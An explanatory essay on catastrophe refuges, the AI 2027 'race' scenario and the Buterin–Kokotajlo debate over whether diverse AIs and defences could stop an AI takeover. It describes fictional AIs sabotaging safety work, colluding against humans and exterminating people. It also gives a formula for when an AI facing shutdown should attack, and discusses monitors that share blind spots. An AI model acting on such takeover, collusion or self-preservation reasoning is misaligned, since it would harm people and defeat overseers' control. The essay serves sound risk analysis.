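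A mainland region can also serve as a refuge from disease. Western Australia shares a long land border with the rest of the country, but it restricted travel and kept infections low for most of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, while still exporting iron ore by ship. Boyd and Wilson, in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, also find that islands did relatively well, although even the best candidates have weaknesses.

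COVID-19 was a mild test in one respect, since most workers stayed healthy enough to keep ports and power stations running. A far deadlier disease would give governments a stronger reason to close their borders. *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?* (Wilson, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) found that rapid closure could be worthwhile for New Zealand in some very severe pandemics, even after counting the losses to tourism and trade. But a deadlier disease might also stop the ships that bring fuel and medicine.

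### Crops with a shared weakness

Potatoes fed much of Ireland's rural population in the 1840s, and about three million people ate little else. Farmers grew new plants from pieces of old ones, so plants of the same variety were nearly identical genetically. The Lumper, a high-yielding potato that did well in poor soil, was especially common. Potato blight, a new disease, arrived in 1845 and destroyed much of the crop that year and even more the next. About a million people died and more than a million emigrated.

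Crop diversity protects people only if some of the crops resist the disease and hungry people can get them. Growing a wider mix of the potatoes then available in Ireland would have helped only a little, because most of them were also vulnerable. A more resistant potato, the Champion, limited losses in later outbreaks. Oats and other grains were unaffected, but many poor families could not afford them, and merchants exported grain during the famine.

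In 1970, southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the United States maize crop. Farmers were growing many different hybrids, but around 85% of the maize had inherited one trait from the same Texas line. Seed companies used this trait because it made the plants' pollen sterile, so workers didn't have to remove the male flowers by hand. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Planting several brands of seed might not have reduced a farmer's risk at all, because every brand could carry the same trait.

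Maize without the Texas trait suffered much less. Seed companies had kept such lines and quickly multiplied them, partly by growing extra seed abroad during the winter. The 1971 harvest was good. Nobody in the United States starved, because the country still had 85% of its maize as well as wheat, soybeans and other foods.

### A threat that diversity would not stop

Growing different varieties would not help against a disease that could infect nearly all of them. In December 2024, the biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* about mirror-image bacteria. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms, like left and right hands, and all known life shares one form for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

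Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to control them. The scientists warned that such bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through many of the world's ecosystems. It is still uncertain whether they could find enough food to thrive outside a laboratory.

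If the warning is right, all life on Earth shares the same vulnerability, so a valley with 50 varieties of potato would be no safer than one with a single variety. Wind, water and animals might also carry the bacteria to remote islands. People might survive in a sealed shelter that grew its own food, the kind of refuge Baum and colleagues describe, but no such shelter has yet supported people for decades without outside help.

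Adamala and her colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. In February 2025, scientists at a meeting to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering also urged people not to create them. UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a precautionary moratorium. These recommendations do not bind governments, but they came long before anyone could make such bacteria, which makes prevention much easier than it would be after an accident.

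### Refuges from an AI

The evidence for refuges comes from hazards that do not search for survivors. Soot cools a remote island only if winds carry it there, and a virus needs a host to bring it ashore. American Samoa's guards had to stop boats, but nobody was looking for another way in. An AI trying to reach an island could try the port, then the airport, and then bribe someone. In Rodriguez's calculation, such an AI would be a shared cause that could affect every group, so 800 groups rather than 80 might make little difference.

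An AI might not need to land in New Zealand. If it controlled shipping or fuel suppliers, it could cut the country off without knowing where anyone lived. Hospitals would run short of insulin and antibiotics, and farmers would run short of diesel. A corrupted software update could also shut down water plants. Most people might survive this, as they might survive the end of trade after a nuclear war, but resisting the AI would be much harder.

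Another weakness of refuges is that they rely on outside warnings. American Samoa's governor closed the border because of radio reports, and Pacific governments acted in 2020 on reports from abroad. An AI that controlled communications could suppress such reports or send false ones. A community that trusted nobody outside would be harder to deceive, but it would also miss real warnings.

Preparation can make a refuge easier to find. Governments can use published rankings to decide where to invest, but an attacker could use the same rankings to work out where organised survivors were most likely to be. Hanson argues that a refuge may have to be isolated, well defended or secret to keep out desperate people. Secrecy would matter even more against an AI, but it is hard to build a shelter without suppliers, permits and electronic records that could reveal it.

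Refuges could still save people from a pathogen that someone made with AI, or from a war caused by an AI that stopped working when the power failed. What happened on the islands in 1918 and 2020 is good evidence in such cases.

A lower-ranked place may be the best refuge from these disasters. Many villages in the highlands of Papua New Guinea have little money, few doctors and unreliable electricity, so they would score badly on most of Boyd and Wilson's factors. But if shipping, fuel supplies and the internet all failed on the same day, the villagers would still have their sweet potato gardens.

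## Whether diverse AI systems and defences would hold

A refuge could do little against an AI that had already defeated everyone else. Some people therefore hope to stop any one AI from getting that far by keeping control of AI systems, security forces and other defences divided among many groups.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how diverse AI systems and defences could fail. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "race", humanity dies out in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

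### The "race" ending of AI 2027

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up its research. One of them, Agent-4, comes to care about succeeding at tasks and gaining influence, and treats the rules it was trained on as an annoyance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people.

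Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving officials better advice than anyone else, so that they come to depend on it. In 2028, DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build robot factories as fast as they can.

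In 2029, the AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries switch to a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. This system is a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, although people think it will serve both nations. It has no rival. To take the land where people live, it later kills almost everyone with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

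Having two powerful AIs in rival countries therefore protects nobody in this story. Human officials also stay in office almost to the end.

### Buterin's disease arithmetic

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). His main objection is that in the scenario, the leading AI's powers grow rapidly while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

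Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that told people at once that they were infected would cut it by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by 1.5. Together:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies away if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R₀ usually put at 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, so Buterin is right that measles would stop spreading, though only just at the top of the range.

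This assumes that the measures work everywhere. If they cover only a share c of the places and contacts through which a disease spreads, each case infects on average:

R = R₀ × (1 − c + c/18)

| Disease | R₀ (approximate) | R with full coverage | Coverage needed to bring R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 2 | 0.11 | 53% |
| Early COVID-19 | 3 | 0.17 | 71% |
| Measles | 15 | 0.83 | 99% |

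Covering half of all transmission would nearly stop a new influenza, but a disease as contagious as measles could spread through the few buildings without filters. The three factors may also overlap, since cleaner air in offices helps less if infected people are already staying at home. The factor of 3 depends on tests that can detect the disease. Without that factor, the reduction is only sixfold, and each measles case would still infect two or three people. Buterin accepts that ordinary PCR tests cannot find an unknown virus, so his argument depends on better tests.

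He thinks a biological attack would probably not annihilate humanity as cleanly as the scenario describes, but would still be extremely dangerous. He says his arguments about disease do not cover mirror-image bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, though he doubts that either could defeat humanity so suddenly.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2025) mostly accepted the biology and agreed that a friendly AI of similar power could prepare defences in time. But he expected the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors in 2028. Misaligned AIs would then develop nearly all new technology, and could leave out any defences that would stop them.

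Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thought people might notice the gap. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. A great idea on the experts' list that the AI had missed would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many worthy projects and neglect a few crucial ones without anyone agreeing that this was sinister. Davidson's test would take little effort and is worth running, but it works only for defences that human experts can think of, and only if managers are already suspicious enough to act on the result.

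### Secure software and honest advice

Buterin also expects computer security to favour defenders in the end. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws. But once everyone had one, developers could find the flaws before releasing their software. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey produced by an AI research tool. His better argument is that anyone who doubts that millions of superintelligent programmers could write secure code should also doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

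That argument applies to new software. Power stations and waterworks often run old equipment for decades, and someone has to replace or update it even after a developer knows how to make it secure. A critic quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* expects "enormous inertia in the real world" to delay the changes in *AI 2027*. That inertia would slow an AI's factories, but also the replacement of old control systems.

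To guard against manipulation, Buterin wants people to have a second AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and checks what other AIs tell them. He thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have one. Kokotajlo answers that nobody in the scenario knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only other AI good enough to check Agent-5 is DeepCent's, which is also misaligned and which American officials would not trust.

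Checking would also be hard because Agent-5 succeeds through ordinary lobbying and excellent advice rather than tricks. *AI 2027* avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. An assistant that flags scams and false rumours might find nothing wrong with most of what Agent-5 does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the discussion without having read Buterin's post, doubted that defensive AI would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before cases appeared. His example is a fair objection to the assumption that defences appear automatically, though it does not prove that other defences will be late.

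### When a doubtful attack is not worth trying

Defences need not be perfect to be useful. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure could discourage an AI that already has a powerful position from attacking. Suppose an AI values total control at 1, its present position at s and its position after a failed attack at f. If p is its chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only when:

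p > (s − f) / (1 − f)

An AI with a comfortable position (s = 0.9) and much to lose (f = 0.2) should attack only if its chance of success is above 87.5%. An AI that expects people to shut it down or replace it might have s = 0.3 and the same f, and it should attack if its chance is above 12.5%. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that people leave alone, and is weaker if they also try to take power away from it.

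Consensus-1 behaves much as this reasoning predicts. It waits unusually long before attacking, to be sure of winning, but it uses the time to build more robots, and by 2030 everyone knows that people would lose a fight. The delay helps people only if their defences improve at least as fast as the AI's power grows.

Kokotajlo accepted that good defences might prevent a sudden and total defeat, and he suspected that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he did not think such defences would win the war, because even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to beat an army of robots from factories in both the United States and China.

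### How far Buterin's preconditions hold

Buterin says that his countermeasures would protect more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI cannot hack the defences of every country or city at once.
- The leading AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

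Armies and police forces are often formally under local control. The world has nearly 200 countries, most with their own armed forces, and the United States alone has about 18,000 police agencies. But many of these forces buy from the same suppliers. For example, about 20 countries fly or have ordered the F-35 fighter, and most of them rely on the United States for the plane's software and spare parts. Buterin worries that governments will all come to depend on Palantir, an American company that analyses data for police forces and armies.

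An accident in 2024 gave some idea of how defences could fail together. On 19 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent a faulty update to computers running the Windows version of its security software, and the computers crashed. TechTarget reported Microsoft's estimate that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet it halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, because the software's buyers were large organisations.

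A product with a small share of the market can therefore still be used in much of what society depends on. The weakness these organisations shared was in a product they had bought to protect themselves. Security software needs deep access to a computer and frequent updates, so a fault in it can spread further than one in an ordinary program.

Diversity limited the damage, because Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers with other security software kept working. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and staff repaired many machines by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines that ran its software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). But an attacker would not have withdrawn the update or published instructions for fixing it. The condition that no AI could disable everything at once probably holds for the whole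 world today, but it may not hold for a single country's airlines or hospitals.

Nobody controls the world's information now. Rival governments, newspapers and platforms contradict each other every day, and China's internet is largely separate from the rest. The danger is that more people will take advice from a few similar AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. An official who checked one model's forecast against another's would often have missed a mistake because both models made it. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, since most forecasters get a surprising election result wrong.

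A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable models, and they rely on even fewer suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold roughly 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure services in 2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips for large AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia and most of its competitors. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Two hospitals that use AI from different developers may therefore share a data centre, and almost certainly share a chip factory. But concentration also makes AI easier to regulate. Buterin himself suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Such a treaty would be much harder to enforce if hundreds of factories could make that hardware.

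### Whether AI models fail together

Organisations can have good reasons to choose the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms may do best to choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list instead of getting an independent assessment of the candidates.

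The same thing can happen with defences. Suppose two agencies watch for attacks, and each has its own detector that misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, both agencies miss 1% of attacks. A shared detector that misses 5% would be better for either agency alone, but both would then miss the same 5%. Separate detectors with correlated errors are not much of an improvement. If each misses a share m of attacks and the correlation between their misses is r:

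P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10% and r at 0.5, both miss 5.5%, which is slightly worse than sharing the better detector.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring about hiring. It calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a similar market and finds no serious risk. But neither hiring model includes an enemy who searches the shared algorithm for weaknesses.

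Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, the most accurate systems will be the least useful as checks on one another.

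Random guessing is a low bar, though, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two sets of questions and allowed for the fact that some are harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank and some of it turned slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, and Manish Raghavan is the co-author of the 2021 hiring model.)

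But difficulty is hard to measure. Researchers infer that a question is hard because many models get it wrong, so a flaw that all the models share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues found almost no apparent correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but a correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data whether the models fail independently on hard questions or are so alike that the analysis cannot detect it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also adjusted for difficulty and still found an average correlation of 0.84 within one group of leading models, but on only 62 tasks.

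When several AIs make the same mistakes, an organisation that relies on them to catch each other's errors faces the same immediate danger whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. Models trained on different data would help if shared training causes the failures, but only better models would help if the problems are simply hard.

Comparing models two at a time can also miss the most important number, which is how often all of them fail. Imagine three monitors that each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two. Each of these patterns fits that description:

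| Pattern of failures | Any two fail together | All three fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Either none fail or exactly two do | 25% | 0% |
| All failures are independent | 25% | 12.5% |
| Either exactly one fails or all three do | 25% | 25% |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have solved those 17. This was about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, the shared failure rate was 12.7%.

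These counts are small, so the plausible range for the maths problems is 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality. Still, 5% may greatly understate the danger from an intelligent opponent. A problem picked at random would defeat every model one time in twenty, but an attacker who had found such a problem could use it every time.

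### Whether rival AIs would check one another

AIs with different flaws might still cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion of Buterin's post, thought that if no superintelligence were aligned, several misaligned ones would likely overthrow humanity together and share the gains. Hundreds of AI agents acted together without permission in July 2026, but they all came from one company, so this is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would cooperate.

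Davidson asked why an AI would side with other AIs when it could side with people. A single defector could report all the others. People could also use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while an AI plotting to break the law would give its partners good reason to doubt its word. People have better prospects of striking a bargain with an AI that still has dangerous rivals than with one that has already won, because an AI with rivals needs allies.

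One commenter suggested that an AI with two misaligned rivals might prefer a deal for 80% of all future resources from humanity to a third of them from the other AIs. The larger offer is the better one only if the AI is likely enough to receive it:

0.80 × P(people win and pay) > 0.33 × P(the AIs win and share)

So the AI should side with people if the chance that they win and pay it is more than about 42% of the chance that the other AIs win and share with it. People's chance could be too low if they were much weaker than the AIs or if the AI did not trust them to pay.

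Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer such a large share, or that they could tell which AIs were loyal once all of them were far cleverer than humans. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a superintelligence would not keep its promises to people. Davidson replied that an AI with modest wants might accept much less than 80%, and that a few people could offer that without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden agreed about AIs with modest wants, and Davidson granted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be good at making deals while people might not be. They still disagreed about how likely it was that one AI would defect from the others, and no experiment has tested this with AIs nearly that capable.

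A trustworthy AI could still lose if it was too far behind. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month gap would be decisive. Davidson thought that if an AI needed several years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, the gap would not matter much. Either could be right, depending on how fast industry grows. If it doubles every year, as it roughly does in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead means about 1.4 times as many robots (2^0.5). If it doubles every month, the same lead means 64 times as many (2⁶). Software improves faster than industry in that scenario, where Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI research every week. At that pace, six months would be worth 26 years. A rival six months behind might therefore hold its own in a war decided by industrial output but lose badly at hacking or persuasion.

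Competition can also do harm without any conspiracy. Kokotajlo would feel safer with several American companies within three months of each other, but only if at least one had a trustworthy AI. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. A close race gives companies a reason to skip that work, so the balance of power that Buterin wants may make it less likely that any of the AIs is on humanity's side. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that even hundreds of companies would be training their AIs with similar methods and data.

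Kokotajlo still agreed with Buterin that it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and trust it to stay friendly. He wants governments to control AGI development jointly. Buterin also favours slowing AI down, and both think more time would allow better defences. They differ most over what happens if nobody slows down. Buterin thinks spreading advanced AI widely would keep power balanced, whereas Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AI has to be trustworthy even if weaker ones are not.

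Researchers could test parts of this dispute now. They could have models from different developers monitor each other, give them a chance to cover up a violation, and see whether a reward for reporting it changes what they do. They could also check whether an attack designed to fool one monitor fools monitors from other companies, which would be more informative than average exam scores. To learn whether shared training causes shared failures, they could train models on deliberately different data and count the problems that all of them still fail. These experiments would provide less evidence about superintelligent AIs, which might behave well only because they recognised the test.

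Governments could test their own dependence more simply. In a drill, they could cut off one cloud company or security supplier for a day and count the hospitals, power companies and police forces that could still do their jobs.

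## How far AI systems depend on human labour

An AI that had defeated every rival would still need chips that people make, buildings that people repair and electricity from power stations that people operate. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of advanced AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would therefore probably doom itself. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* calls this "mass suicide". One reader replied that this is probably true today, but only until AI systems can maintain themselves. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to run without human maintainers reflects the same dependence.

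The argument assumes an AI that plans ahead and has long-term goals, which it could not pursue if its electricity supply failed. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power. An AI might also misjudge how much it needs people. The argument does not apply to a person who uses AI to make a pathogen.

An AI could try to learn the necessary skills before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that it would have to test them, since otherwise its future would depend on its first attempt to run a chip factory. People would find a secret chip factory much more easily than a secret intention. But if companies automate their own factories for profit, the AI will practise openly and with their help.

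Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls the end point of this process a self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, such a population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using its own robots, mines and factories.

### Electricity, cooling and repairs

A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls make most of the small adjustments, and people deal with what the controls can't. On 14 August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were sagging into overgrown trees and failing. Within about two hours, the failures spread across the region and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Most faults do not spread like this, but a grid with nobody to respond would probably fail within hours or days.

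Power stations vary in how long they could run unattended. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but its safety systems would shut it down if the grid failed. Coal stations often keep several weeks of fuel on site, while gas stations need a steady supply of gas by pipeline. Many small hydroelectric stations already run without staff on site, and solar panels lose about 1% of their output each year.

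An AI that planned to do without people might choose solar panels and batteries. Suppose it needed 10,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, for a total of 15 megawatts. Solar panels in a sunny place produce on average about a quarter of their rated power, so the AI would need a solar farm rated at about 60 megawatts. Many existing farms are larger.

Data centres have backup batteries that last for minutes and backup diesel generators that typically have fuel for a day or two. Data centres also need constant cooling. When London reached 40 °C in July 2022, cooling systems failed at data centres that Google and Oracle used, and both companies had to switch off machines.

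The chips themselves could last much longer. AI Impacts puts their working life at five to seven years. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and roughly half involved faults in the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9% of its chips in a year, and more than 60% would still have worked after five years. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

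Microsoft tested unattended operation by sealing more than 850 servers in a container on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, for two years. Nobody could repair them, yet they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. But the container got its electricity from the shore.

If everyone died now, most AI systems would probably lose power within days, but their chips would still be usable for years. An AI with its own power supply and a few capable robots would have some time to rebuild the rest of the supply chain. It could also take spare chips from abandoned data centres.

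### Spare parts, chips and raw materials

Some spare parts take years to get even when people are making them. Manufacturers build the largest power transformers to order, and buyers have recently waited two to four years for one.

Chip factories cope badly with interruptions. In June 2019, a power cut of about 13 minutes stopped a group of memory-chip factories in Yokkaichi, Japan, and they took about a month to return to normal. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate whether AI could take over this kind of work. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems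 on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

An AI might also avoid the most difficult technology. For example, it could draw chip patterns with electron beams, which is far slower than the leading method but uses much simpler machines. Companies don't mass-produce chips this way because it would be too expensive, but an AI without competitors could accept the low output.

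Mining and transport use advanced automation but still need people on site. Rio Tinto runs driverless trains from its iron ore mines in Western Australia, and staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But people still repair the trains and the track. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work but someone still has to be there for the other 1%.

A storm can also close a mine that much of the industry depends on. Most of the high-purity quartz that manufacturers use in melting silicon for chips comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production there in September 2024. Crews began restarting it within weeks, and without them it might never have restarted.

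Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

### What robots could do in 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. IFR gives a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66 (IFR, 2026). Many of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement and could not repair a pump or climb a pole.

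Humanoid robots might eventually do such jobs, but even the shipment figures conflict. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another firm's figure of 19,100. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as saying that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

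Analysts also disagree about what humanoid robots are used for. Counterpoint Research puts over 60% of them in entertainment, data collection and research, 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehouses and logistics. The research firm IDC (2026) found more than 85% in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. But the firm in WAM's report assigns over 70% to "industrial and commercial applications", a category that might include robots for hire at shows. By Counterpoint Research's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in all of 2025.

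The number of robots matters less than what they can do without help. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available AI models on a robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same arm by remote control. Because both used the same arm, most of the gap came from the AI rather than the hardware. This supports Cotra's view that robots' "brains" are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, at least for simple tasks.

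*Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an earlier presentation about the same project, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists. At that rate, a robot working around the clock would need help about 360 times a day. One model's score fell by 22 percentage points when something blocked a camera.

*X2Real* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated tabletop tasks. All four models tested did worse in unfamiliar conditions, and the success rate of the developers' own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Another model, DreamZero, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks even in familiar conditions, though it made partial progress on many more.

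Companies may have better private models, and a robot that does one job in a factory can be much more reliable than these tests suggest. But keeping an AI supply chain running would involve thousands of different jobs, many of them in places not designed for robots.

Lee thinks durability matters as much as skill. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week creates work for whoever repairs it. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to spread quickly. The company behind them has grown, but its robots are still far from common. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits held it back.

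### If robots built robots

AI systems could quickly stop depending on human labour once robots were good enough to build more robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would make little sense without workers to run them, but if factories could also build robots to do that work, the economy could reinvest far more of its output.

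Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new technology except AGI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, including by controlling robots.

Growth would start more slowly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* explains that today's economy produces too little machinery and raw metal to switch at once to rapid growth. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

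Other researchers are more cautious. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double output in about 2.6 years. It calls high confidence in such growth unwarranted, partly because the prediction applies economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. A note posted with Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is.

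Starting from today's 5 million industrial robots, the number after t years would be:

N = 5 million × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in years. It is about eight at the current growth rate of 9% a year and about one in Binder's fastest estimate.

| Number of robots | Doubling every 8 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 years | 1 year |
| 100 million | about 35 years | about 4.3 years |
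| 1 billion | about 61 years | about 7.6 years |

Lee thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. The table is generous because it counts simple factory arms as if they could do any job. If we start instead from the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship in 2026, reaching 100 million takes 11 doublings. IDC expects annual shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. At that pace, 100 million would take nearly 200 years, so robots could replace people in the 2030s only if production grew far beyond IDC's 2030 forecast.

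Rapid growth would not necessarily make an AI self-sufficient, since an economy could be 95% automated and growing explosively but still need human workers. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. But if everyone died, nobody would do that task, and production could stop.

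### Working for an AI

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical jobs. An AI that needed human workers could pay them, threaten them or hide what their work was for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium for its first atomic bombs. Most of them learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

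AI Impacts points out that people with the relevant skills live all over the world, so controlling all of them would be much harder than persuading a small group. This is a good reply while AI needs tens of millions of workers, but it becomes weaker as that number falls. Cotra worries that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing helpers or coerced workers could be enough.

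The workers also might not need rare skills. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, though he hopes the workers would refuse. Refusing could hurt the workers even without threats, since shutting down a power station would also cut off their own hospitals and water pumps. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that an AI would not need to force anyone, because people are already working hard to build its data centres and chip factories.

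Needing human workers would not give an AI a reason to keep everyone alive. Suppose it needed 20 million workers, and each of them needed three other people to grow food, provide care or raise the next generation. It would then have a reason to keep 80 million people alive, about 1% of humanity. Keeping them alive would prevent extinction, but billions of other people could still die.

### How long the protection lasts

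Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient within five years, and will more likely than not do so within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

The evidence from robotics supports Lee's view of the next few years, because robots that need help every few minutes are a long way from running a power grid. It is less informative about the mid-2030s, because Cotra's forecast depends on AI becoming much more capable, and a more capable AI could improve the robots as well as control them. It might also develop tiny self-replicating machines, partly based on biology, that would not need today's factories. Lee thinks this could take decades but does not rule it out.

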